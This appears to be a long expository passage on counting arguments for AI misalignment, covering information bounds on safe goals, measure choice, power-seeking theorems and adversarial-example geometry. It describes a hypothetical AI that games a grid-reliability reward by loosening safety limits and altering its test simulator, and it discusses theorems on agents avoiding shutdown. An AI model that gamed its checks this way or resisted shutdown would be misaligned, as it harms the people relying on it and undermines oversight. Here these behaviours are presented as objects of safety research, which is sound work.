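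## How small the acceptable set is, and who chooses the measure

In high dimensions, nearly every goal lies close to an acceptable one unless the acceptable set is extremely small. The examples so far mostly assumed the set's size. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues derive something close to an actual size by asking how much information about human preferences a goal must contain before a very capable AI can safely pursue it.

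### A designer, a proxy and an unknown environment

In the model, a designer has a true reward function that gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. This function is too complex to write down, so the AI gets a proxy reward function instead. The environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The designer must choose the proxy before learning what the environment is like. The AI then learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

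The proxy's mutual information with the true reward function measures how many bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. If the AI builds its proxy from a message of fixed length, the message must have at least that many bits. If it builds the proxy from human judgements about which of two outcomes is better, each judgement carries at most one bit, so a proxy with a million bits of mutual information needs at least a million judgements (derived here).

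Catastrophe again means falling below a threshold between two reference values. The upper one, contemporary value, is the best a policy chosen in complete ignorance can achieve on average. The lower one, primordial value, is the best an AI can achieve by optimising a reward function chosen in complete ignorance.

Marklund and colleagues describe an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. If the AI acts at random, the grid keeps running more or less as before, because getting even one harmful change accepted takes skill. But suppose a skilled AI maximises a reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The result could be a catastrophic blackout.

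### How many bits a safe goal needs

The attainability of an outcome is the chance that an AI that knew the environment and aimed for that outcome would achieve it, averaged over environments. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome, v the threshold for catastrophe, and q the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. By Theorem 1, a proxy that keeps the AI's average performance at or above v must contain at least

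(1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits about the true reward function. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability q. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are unrelated to what is attainable.

A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and unsafe ones a reward of 0. Suppose 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, 1 in a million is independently attainable in any given environment, and 90 per cent of policies are safe. The contemporary value is then 0.9 and the primordial value 0.001, and we can put the threshold at 0.5.

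We now sort all the outcomes at random into a million groups, and the environment makes exactly one group attainable. The AI will bring about its favourite outcome in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the AI's favourites must be safe in about half of the groups. A favourite chosen without regard to human preferences is safe 1 time in 1,000. Raising that to 1 in 2 takes about 4 bits per group, and information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is 4 million bits (the numbers are derived here). Theorem 1 gives 2 million, because it adds half a standard deviation to q to cover less simple rewards.

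The bound is fairly tight. A proxy could rank a list of 693,000 safe outcomes above all others, and at least one of them would be attainable half the time. Specifying each safe outcome takes about 10 bits, so about 7 million bits are enough (derived here). Marklund and colleagues describe such a list as a contingency plan. Knowing one safe outcome isn't enough, because the environment will probably rule it out.

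Four million bits is half a megabyte, less than many photographs, so the conclusion that safe goals are impractical to specify depends on much larger numbers. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, because it includes everything the agent will ever observe, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the factor in square brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits can pick one out from a shared random list, even if each entry is terabytes long. The factor reaches a terabyte only if the safe share is around 2 to the power of minus several trillion (derived here).

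In the model, the size of the acceptable set also depends on how hard the AI optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy with very little information can still beat the contemporary value if the AI is kept close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies, provided that some of these policies turn out better than others. Their proof uses a proxy made of noise plus a tiny multiple of the true reward function. With many outcomes, such a goal is nearly at right angles to human values. An AI that optimises it mildly can still beat the contemporary value, but one that optimises it perfectly would produce a catastrophe.

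### If similar outcomes have similar value

The assumption of independent rewards is very strong. Under it, an AI that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single grain of sand. The assumption also rules out any short description of human preferences. If someone could write the true reward function as a million-bit computer program, a million bits would be enough for a perfect proxy, so no valid argument could show that 4 million are necessary (derived here).

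Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, the AI knows which outcomes belong together, and different cells are independent. The formula stays the same except that a is now the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the chance that a capable AI could reach some outcome in it.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. But the bound stays the same only if they are attainable in the same environments. Suppose each cell contains 1,000 outcomes. If they are always attainable together, a cell is attainable 1 time in a million and the bound is still 4 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, a cell is attainable about 1 time in 1,000 and the bound drops to 4,000 bits. With a million independent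 outcomes per cell, it drops to about 6 bits (derived here).

Real networks generalise far better than they could if their answers to different inputs were independent. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so describing an arbitrary table of answers takes about 179 megabytes. The training data contained 992 problems, whose answers amount to less than 2 kilobytes (derived here). If the answers to different problems were unrelated, the network could learn nothing from those 992 about the remaining 99,999,008. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to problems outside their training data.

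Human values are much less regular than addition, and Marklund and colleagues leave richer generalisation to future work. Their theorems are best read as showing what follows if values have as little structure as the cells allow. How much structure values have, and whether an AI would generalise as people do, are empirical questions.

### From bits to the size of the set

A lower limit on the bits needed to obtain an acceptable goal also puts an upper limit on the measure of the acceptable set. Suppose the designer and the AI share a long list of goals drawn at random from some measure, and each goal is acceptable with probability p. The designer can send the AI the position of the first acceptable goal on the list. That position is typically around 1/p, which takes about log₂(1/p) bits to write down. So if every way of obtaining an acceptable goal takes at least B bits, p can't be much larger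 than 2^-B (derived here).

Writing down a position of unpredictable length takes a few extra bits, and their number grows only with the logarithm of B. Mutual information, the quantity in the theorems, doesn't include these extra bits. The designer's goal follows the original measure restricted to the acceptable set. The KL divergence of this restricted measure from the original is exactly log₂(1/p), so the mutual information is at most the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible human goals.

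In the toy case, p is at most about 2^-4,000,000. This bound holds for the uniform measure and for any other measure chosen without information about human preferences. A different measure could make p larger for some possible human goals, but only by making it smaller for others.

That number is so tiny because the goal has to work across environments that nobody knows yet. In the same model with a single known environment, an AI with a random goal brings about a random attainable outcome, which is safe 1 time in 1,000. The acceptable set then has measure 1/1,000, and 10 bits are enough to find a member.

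Even the smaller set can lie close to nearly every goal, because distance depends on the set's improbability in bits per dimension. If there are 10 billion outcomes, about 10,000 are attainable in each environment and about 10 of those are safe. A random goal ranks 693,000 safe outcomes at the top with a probability of about 2^-7,000,000, so the probability of the acceptable set is at least that high. Seven million bits over 10 billion dimensions is 0.0007 bits per dimension, and by the distance formula a typical random goal is then at most about 0.03 from an acceptable one. A distance of 0.37 would require a tenth of a bit per dimension, or a billion bits (derived here).

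In this model, the bits per dimension roughly equal the bits needed to pick out one safe outcome divided by the number of outcomes attainable in each environment. The more outcomes are attainable, the closer the nearest acceptable goal is. The AI can reach a safe outcome only if about 1,000 or more outcomes are attainable, and even with 1,000, the nearest acceptable goal is at most about 0.1 away (derived here).

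As before, the short distance doesn't make the acceptable goal easier to find. A random goal contains no information about human preferences, so someone correcting one still has to supply at least 4 million bits.

### A small change in the measure

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem of choosing a measure. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

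If we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the line.

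Those answers differ by a factor of two at most. In a high-dimensional space, two measures that look almost the same can give opposite answers. Take a goal made of 10,000 utilities, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Suppose humans like half of the outcomes and dislike the other half, all equally strongly. Now move the centre of each bell curve by 0.1, upwards for the outcomes humans like and downwards for the rest. (If they all moved the same way, the AI's choices would not change.)

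For any single utility, the old and new distributions share 96 per cent of their probability. But the centres of the two distributions of whole goals are 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 apart, and each distribution has a standard deviation of only 1 along the line between them. A cut halfway between the centres is 5 standard deviations from each, so each distribution has only 1 part in 3.5 million of its probability beyond the cut. The overlap is the sum of these two parts, about 1 part in 1.7 million (derived here).

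| Dimension n | Overlap after moving every utility by 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 4 × 10^55 |

This shift amounts to the weight of 0.1 on human values in the earlier example, and it can reverse a verdict. If a goal is acceptable when its cosine with human values is at least 0.05, about 1 goal in 3.5 million passes under the original measure, but all but about 1 in 3 million pass under the new one.

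However, very few small changes reverse the verdict. There are 2^10,000 ways to move each utility up or down by 0.1. Each yields a measure almost completely separate from the original, but most of these changes have nothing to do with human values. A typical one leaves the share of acceptable goals between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 6 million (derived here). To reverse the verdict, a change has to be correlated with what humans want.

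### Is there a reasonable measure that makes acceptable goals common?

In a discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended a broad version of the claim that most goals are misaligned. He agreed that a counting argument needs a measure, but held that an AI would care about things other than human values under every measure that seems reasonable or that anyone can define well.

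Another commenter asked what counting goals adds once some goals have more weight than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Habryka replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probability, and that the generalisations a network might learn would still mostly be unwanted, but gave no calculation to support this.

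Belrose and Pope reject indifference altogether. A coin or a die gives equal chances only because people designed it to. Someone who applied indifference to a die's resting angle instead of its six faces would expect it to sometimes balance on a corner. They also mention the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to whatever explains the other quantities. They don't accept it, but note that it could support counting goals if an AI had a separate slot for its goal that explained the rest of its behaviour. They doubt that training produces such slots, since it is generally better to train a network as a whole.

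The toy case above partly supports Habryka, because acceptable goals in it are rare under every measure that is independent of human preferences. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* similarly argues, in informal terms, that almost any way of listing an AI's possible goals makes friendly ones rare unless it builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. Most small changes to a measure leave acceptable goals rare, as the 2^10,000 patterns show, but training does not choose among those changes at random. Developers train AI systems on data that people produced, partly to give the systems information about what people want.

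### Strings of bits

Part of the quarrel was about what to count. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake. In their comparison with memorisation, they counted functions, meaning complete tables of answers like the one for addition. Hubinger thought a sound argument requires counting the programs or algorithms that produce the answers.

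Suppose a computer reads its program from an endless string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program that fits a straight line to the data takes 100 bits, and one that memorises every data point takes 1,000. The computer runs the line-fitting program whenever the string begins with those 100 bits, whatever comes after them. This has a probability of 2^-100, compared with 2^-1,000 for any one memorising program. Even if there are 2^500 memorising programs, the line-fitting program is 2^400 times as likely as all of them together (this report's own calculation). Treating all bits alike therefore favours simple rules.

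A critic replied that no probability distribution gives every infinite string the same positive probability, and that favouring short programs is a substantive assumption. The first point is true but doesn't weaken the argument. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which covers an idealised prediction method built on such measures, describes how to define a measure on infinite strings through their beginnings. The empty beginning gets probability 1, and the probability of each beginning is divided between its two continuations. If the split is always equal, every beginning of length k gets probability 2^-k. Each complete infinite string then has probability zero, just as a dart has probability zero of hitting any exact point on a dartboard.

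The second point is stronger. Someone has to choose the computer that reads the strings, and that choice can affect which programs are short. Belrose and Pope also object that no real machine can carry out this idealised method, and that neural networks look nothing like it. Hubinger agreed that it is a poor guide to neural networks and preferred to count settings of a network's parameters, but thought that nobody understood those well enough yet.

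A preference for simplicity doesn't make acceptable goals common either. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay compared a program that spells out the goal of helpfulness with a shorter program that takes whatever bits come next as its goal, which makes the goal random. If spelling out an acceptable goal takes an extra K bits, this measure makes such goals about 2^-K times as likely as random ones. K might be large if the program has to describe human values from scratch, and much smaller if it can refer to a model of people that the AI already has.

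### "Most" reward functions

The best-known theorems about most reward functions don't rely on a single measure. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most reward functions, an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open as by closing them off. "Most" here refers to the versions they get by taking any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way. Being switched off leaves an agent with only one state, so under most shuffles it does better by staying on.

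Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reveals little about any particular agent, because an AI acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The theorem would matter if the AI could easily have ended up with a shuffled version, for instance after slightly different training, but the model doesn't include training. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that the person will commit one.

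Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we list the states. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the AI can never leave and in which it might count different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI systems safe, or a sensible AI would treat all the states of Dreamland as much the same, in which case counting states was the wrong method from the start.

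The uniform measure has the same weakness. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 outcomes are acceptable, so 1 random goal in 100 favours an acceptable outcome. If we split each acceptable outcome into 99 more detailed ones, there are 9,900 acceptable outcomes and 9,900 unacceptable ones. Half of all random goals now favour an acceptable outcome, although nothing in the world has changed (derived here).

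Thorstad's own optimism rests on the claim that capable systems trained on a wide range of data learn moral concepts well. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but it is weak evidence about the goals the model would act on. The objection to shuffling doesn't depend on this example, because we can't turn a share of shuffled goals into a probability without a model of how AI systems acquire their values.

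### The measure that training produces

Engineers draw a network's initial parameters at random from a known measure, usually a bell curve or something similar, and training then changes them step by step in response to data. If an AI has a goal after training, the relevant measure of a set of goals is the share of training runs that produce a goal in that set. This measure depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, and there is no reason for it to be uniform over goals.

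One experiment shows how different the two measures can be. Belrose and Pope report that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. These networks classified almost all of the training data correctly but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Many of them lay close to the path that ordinary training took through the space of possible parameters. Ordinary training still reached a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new data, so the presence of bad networks nearby didn't make them a likely result.

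Training can also favour the wrong goal. In an experiment cited in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. A small change in the data therefore changed which goal the same training method produced.

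Gyges compares training to evolution, where new working parts are usually variations on old ones. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so the odds of assembling either from nothing are irrelevant to how it arose. Gyges argues that developers likewise search outwards from existing systems and human data, and do not draw from the space of all possible minds. *Counting arguments in AI safety* is more cautious. Very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that just as reliably produces AI systems that don't kill us.

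If the goals that a training method produces form a single high-dimensional cloud without wide gaps, concentration applies to training runs too. Repeated runs would nearly all pass or nearly all fail a test based on a smooth score, unless the threshold was close to the typical score (derived here). One commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* made up some odds for illustration: next to no chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly, perhaps 20 per cent after training on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. Each of the last two figures is an average over possibilities that range from near certainty to practically no chance. Someone who forecasts 50 per cent in this sense is unsure where the cloud lies, and repeating the training with new random starting points would probably give the same verdict almost every time.

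## Experiments on classifiers: does the expansion appear in practice?

No experiment has measured how far AI goals lie from acceptable ones, but researchers have tested the expansion theorem on image classifiers. Here the points are inputs, such as photographs written as lists of pixel values, and the set to expand is the error set, which contains the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. This is only an analogy for goals, and the small set is now the one people want to avoid. But the geometric question is the same in both cases, namely whether a set that random draws hardly ever hit can lie close to almost every point.

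A classifier may label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, yet almost any of them can be altered, too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and they turned to the theorem to try to explain why such accurate classifiers have them.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler dataset of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from. The points are spread uniformly over each sphere, so the assumptions of the expansion theorem hold by construction.

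A small neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. But a search of the inner sphere found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

When the team repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though that doesn't prove that none exist. In 100 dimensions, the mean distance settled at about 0.7.

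The paper also proves a limit on this distance that holds for any classifier. Let z be the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a bell curve has a share of its probability equal to the error rate. The mean distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

z/√n.

With n = 500, the distance limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.23 at 1 in 10 million (derived here). Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the limit.

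Errors lie this far away only if they form a cap, and could be much closer in practice. To test this, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models, using three network designs, five amounts of training data and four random starts for each combination. They measured error rates and distances several times during training. The distances were always close to the theoretical maximum, and a network with 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as a far simpler one. In this respect the networks' error sets behaved like caps. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because they made no errors in a million samples and their error rates couldn't be estimated.

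However, errors were not inevitable. One of the three designs draws its boundary as an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients and classifies every point correctly if each coefficient is between about 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside this range, but the estimated error rate was only about 1 in 10^20. A typical point has a small component in every direction, so the effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out. The model misclassifies only points that lie unusually far along the directions with wrong coefficients.

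When the team started this network from a perfect boundary and kept training it, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps. Training improved the average score on typical points but worsened performance on the worst cases.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the theoretical result to many other spaces in which large sets expand quickly. For any classifier with a fixed error rate in these spaces, most inputs are within a distance of order √n of an error. If a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of strings of 10,000 random bits, Ledoux's bound implies that at least 99 per cent of strings are within about 610 bit flips of an error (derived here).

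### Photographs with artificial noise

Adding noise can make the assumptions hold for real photographs too. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added a random number from a bell curve to each pixel value of a photograph. The noisy copies of one photograph form a Gaussian cloud around it, so the Gaussian version of the expansion theorem applies to them whatever the photograph shows.

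CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a noisy copy is typically 5.54 from the original. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong. By the theorem, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, which is less than a twentieth of the distance the noise moved them. In three dimensions the noise would move a point by only about 0.17, so an error 0.23 away would not be surprising.

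The team tested five classifiers, some on CIFAR-10 and some on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image they made 1,000 noisy copies and estimated the median distance to an error. For all five classifiers this distance was close to the theoretical maximum, as it had been for the networks on the spheres.

The theorem gives no guarantee about the original photograph, which is a single point at the centre of the cloud, but the nearest error found was usually about as far from it as it would be with a flat boundary. In one example, noise moved copies of a panda photograph about 31.4 from the original, and a classifier mistook about 1 in 1,000 of them for a miniature poodle. With a flat boundary, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the original, and the researchers found one at 0.189.

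One solution is to eliminate errors on noisy images, but this is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a network on images with noise of standard deviation 0.15 until it classified 99.9 per cent of its training images correctly. On new images with the same level of noise, it classified 77.5 per cent correctly.

### When the data fill only a small region

Without artificial noise, everything depends on how photographs are distributed. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that makes this dependence explicit. It doesn't require any errors, because the set to expand is everything that the classifier assigns to other classes. Suppose the classifier assigns a class, say cats, to at most half of the sphere. Then a random cat is either misclassified or within d of a point with another label, with probability at least

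1 − V√(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)d²/2).

V is the greatest density of cats anywhere on the sphere, divided by the uniform density. V is 1 if cats are spread evenly over the whole sphere, and 1,000 if they are spread evenly over a thousandth of it. The theorem is informative only if V is not too large, a requirement known as the bounded-density condition.

Photographs fit more naturally into a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct a slip in its statement. The corrected version says that the share of a class that is correctly classified and farther than d from any other label is at most U exp(−πd²)/(2πd), where U is the class's greatest density relative to the uniform density. If the class is spread uniformly over the cube, U is 1, and at most about 3 in 10 million of its inputs are correctly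 classified and farther than 2 from any other label, however many dimensions there are.

Modest restrictions on the data make this guarantee useless. Suppose the images in a class use only half of the range of each of their 3,072 numbers. U is then at least 2^3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until d reaches 26, which is more than the typical distance between two uniformly random points in the cube, about 22.6 (derived here).

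Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding dimensions does not necessarily make images easier to misclassify. They enlarged images from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height raises the dimension from 784 to 3,136 and doubles all distances between images. After adjusting for the doubled distances, the best possible classifier for the large images is exactly as robust as the best one for the small images.

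Ordinary training nevertheless produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Networks trained specifically for robustness behaved roughly as the theory predicts, tolerating twice as large a change each time the image width doubled. CIFAR-10 photographs have slightly fewer dimensions than the 56 × 56 digits, but classifiers for them were far more vulnerable. The paper attributes the difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

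People recognise objects reliably despite small changes to an image, which suggests that natural images avoid the worst case. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a region of extremely small volume. They call this concentration, which is easily confused with the concentration of measure behind Lévy's lemma. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation.

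The reason is again the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. We scale the inputs to fit inside the unit ball and consider the set of cats that keep their label after any change of length up to d. If the expansion of this set by d still fits inside the ball, the set can fill at most (1 − d)^n of the ball's volume, where n is the number of dimensions. With d = 0.1 and n = 3,072, that is less than 1 part in 10^140 (derived here).

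Localisation is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy tiny adjacent regions. Pal and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition, which requires the regions to be well separated.

### Measuring how much real image sets expand

In an early test on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of images as large as a typical error set but far from most other images. They made a flat cut across the direction in which the digits vary most. The set beyond the cut held 1 per cent of the images, and the average image was 6.59 away from it. An ordinary network they trained misclassified 0.7 per cent of the images, and the average image was only 1.3 away from an error. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a classifier with about the same error rate whose errors are five times as far away.

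*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general method. For a given error rate, the researchers looked for the set of images that expands the least. Since nobody can check every possible set, they considered only those that a limited number of boxes or balls can describe. They proved that the answer approaches the true one if the numbers of images and shapes grow together at suitable rates. In the version with boxes, these cover the densest clusters of images, and everything outside them is the error set.

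The researchers measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. The table compares the best sets they found with the error sets of real classifiers trained for robustness:

| Image collection | Largest change to a pixel value | Best set found, before and after expansion | Real classifier's errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.35% and 8.28% | 1.20% and 10.70% |
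| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 14.22% and 29.21% | 12.70% and 52.96% |

On MNIST, the real classifier is close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, 53 per cent of the images are within reach of the classifier's errors, while the estimated minimum for an error set of about the same size is 29 per cent. A smaller set, containing 5.94 per cent of the images, expanded to only 18.13 per cent.

The contrast with the theory is even greater for straight-line distance. One set contained 5.12 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, and expanding it by 0.98 raised this to 6.56 per cent. If the images were spread uniformly through their cube, expanding any set of that size by the same distance would have raised its share to at least 79 per cent (derived here).

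Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. A set with little expansion exists, but a learning algorithm may not be able to produce a classifier whose errors form that set.

### The same images at rising resolution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and comparing the two datasets mixes the effect of dimension with that of image content. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by shrinking large images to several sizes. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators. The main experiments used four sizes, from 64 × 64 pixels (12,288 numbers per image) to 400 × 400 pixels (480,000 numbers per image).

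To measure localisation, they calculated the volume of a box drawn around all the images of a class and aligned with the directions in which those images vary. This requires more images than dimensions, so they used images no larger than 96 × 96 and generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering. They treat these copies as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class.

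The boxes were tiny and became relatively smaller as resolution rose. For seeds, the sides of the box averaged about 45 per cent of the full range of a pixel value at 32 × 32 and about 5 per cent at 96 × 96. These figures are geometric means derived here from the reported volumes. The other two collections showed the same trend. With classes this localised, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information at the distances that matter in practice.

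Higher resolution made errors easier to reach, although one might have expected the opposite. The team trained 192 networks, using each of four designs with ordinary training and with three kinds of defence. For each network they estimated the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to cause an error in 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Even for the most robust network at each image size, this quantity fell by a factor of between 6 and 23 from the smallest images to the largest.

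The mean squared change can fall while the straight-line distance rises, because the larger images have 39 times as many numbers. Both are shown here for the most robust networks (the distances are derived here from the published figures):

| Image collection | Fall in mean squared change | Distance at 64 × 64 | Distance at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
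| AI-generated pictures | 23-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If images were uniform in the cube, the theoretical limit on straight-line distance would stay the same at every resolution, so the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. If higher resolution only copied pixels, as with the enlarged digits, it would not fall for the best possible classifier. In the measurements, errors do get closer relative to the size of the image as resolution rises, but more slowly than they would in a uniform cube.

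The theorem can't be the explanation, because its assumption about density fails badly for these images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the design of neural networks.

### Reaching one chosen class

Most of these experiments count any wrong answer as an error, but the same study also measured how far an image has to move before the classifier assigns it to one particular class. Moving an image into a particular class is the closest analogue in the classifier literature to moving a goal into a small acceptable set. The earlier theorem implies that reaching a particular class, rather than any wrong one, takes little extra distance if every class fills at least a fixed share of the cube.

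Moving an image into a chosen class took a moderately larger change than causing any error. With the largest images, the average straight-line distance to a chosen class was 1.5 times the distance to any error for the seed photographs, 1.6 times for the food photographs and 2.0 times for the AI-generated pictures. These figures are derived here from the reported ratios of squared changes. The hardest class to reach took no more than about 2.6 times the distance. No combination of starting class and target class proved out of reach in practice.

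At the lowest resolution, the average ratio was about 1.9 in all three collections. As resolution increased, it fell steadily for food and mostly fell for seeds, in line with the theorem, but for AI-generated pictures it fell and then rose again. The authors suggest that ratios are less reliable for these pictures because the changes are so small.

These target sets are very large compared with those in the goal examples. With 10 to 30 classes, the average class fills at least a thirtieth of the cube, though individual classes may fill much less. An acceptable set of measure 2^-100 is far smaller.

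### A rival explanation from the shape of the accepted region

All classifiers for CIFAR-10 take inputs with 3,072 dimensions, but some are much more robust than others, so the number of input dimensions can't explain the difference. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead estimated the dimension of the region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class. It was about 3,060 for a standard network, whereas the natural images in a class extend in only 10 to 20 dimensions. Most inputs in these regions look like noise to people.

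As a simple model, suppose the region lies in a flat slice with d of the cube's D dimensions. Even if the region fills the slice, a random image still differs from it in the other D − d dimensions, each of which adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. A region in a slice with few dimensions is therefore almost as far from a random image as another random image is, while a region that extends in nearly every dimension can be close to every image.

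Across 18 networks, as expected, the more robust the network, the lower the effective dimension of its regions and the farther they were from random images. The squared distance ranged from near zero to about 600, compared with 512 between two random images. Even the most robust networks had regions with an effective dimension of about 250.

The starting images for this measurement were uniform in the cube, so the expansion theorem applies, and we can use it in reverse to bound a region's size from its distance. A region at a typical squared distance of 600 can fill at most about 1 part in 10^800 of the cube (derived here). The reported distances are upper limits, so applying this bound assumes that the search found nearly the shortest route. On that assumption, the robust networks kept a class far from random images only by assigning it an extremely small share of all inputs.

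Salvatore and colleagues propose that the number of dimensions is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. But the evidence across networks is correlational, and training for robustness could also change other features of the regions. For AI alignment, they suggest that getting good behaviour across an enormous space of possible inputs may be even harder than solving adversarial examples.

### What carries over to goals

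The expansion theorem predicted distances well on the two spheres and for photographs with artificial noise, where researchers had chosen the distribution themselves. Its assumptions also hold for goals drawn uniformly from a sphere. Short distances also occur on natural photographs, but the theorem doesn't account for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result a warning about geometry and says it is "likely not by itself" the explanation of adversarial examples in practice.

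The bounded-density condition carries over to goals that training produces. If no region of the goal space is more than V times as likely under training as under the uniform measure, then expanding a set that covers half of the sphere by d misses at most ½V exp(−nd²/2) of the trained goals. With n = 10,000 and d = 0.1, V can be as large as 10^20 and the expanded set still includes 99 per cent of them. At V = 10^22, which is about 73 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per utility, the bound guarantees almost nothing (derived here).

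Photographs are far more localised than this. If trained goals were as localised as the seed photographs at the lowest resolution (about 1.2 bits per number), the theorem would guarantee nothing at distances below 1.26, which is not much less than the typical distance between two random goals (derived here). Nobody knows how localised trained goals are, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether they lie near the edge of the acceptable set. The photographs show that they might, even if they are too localised for the theorem to guarantee it.

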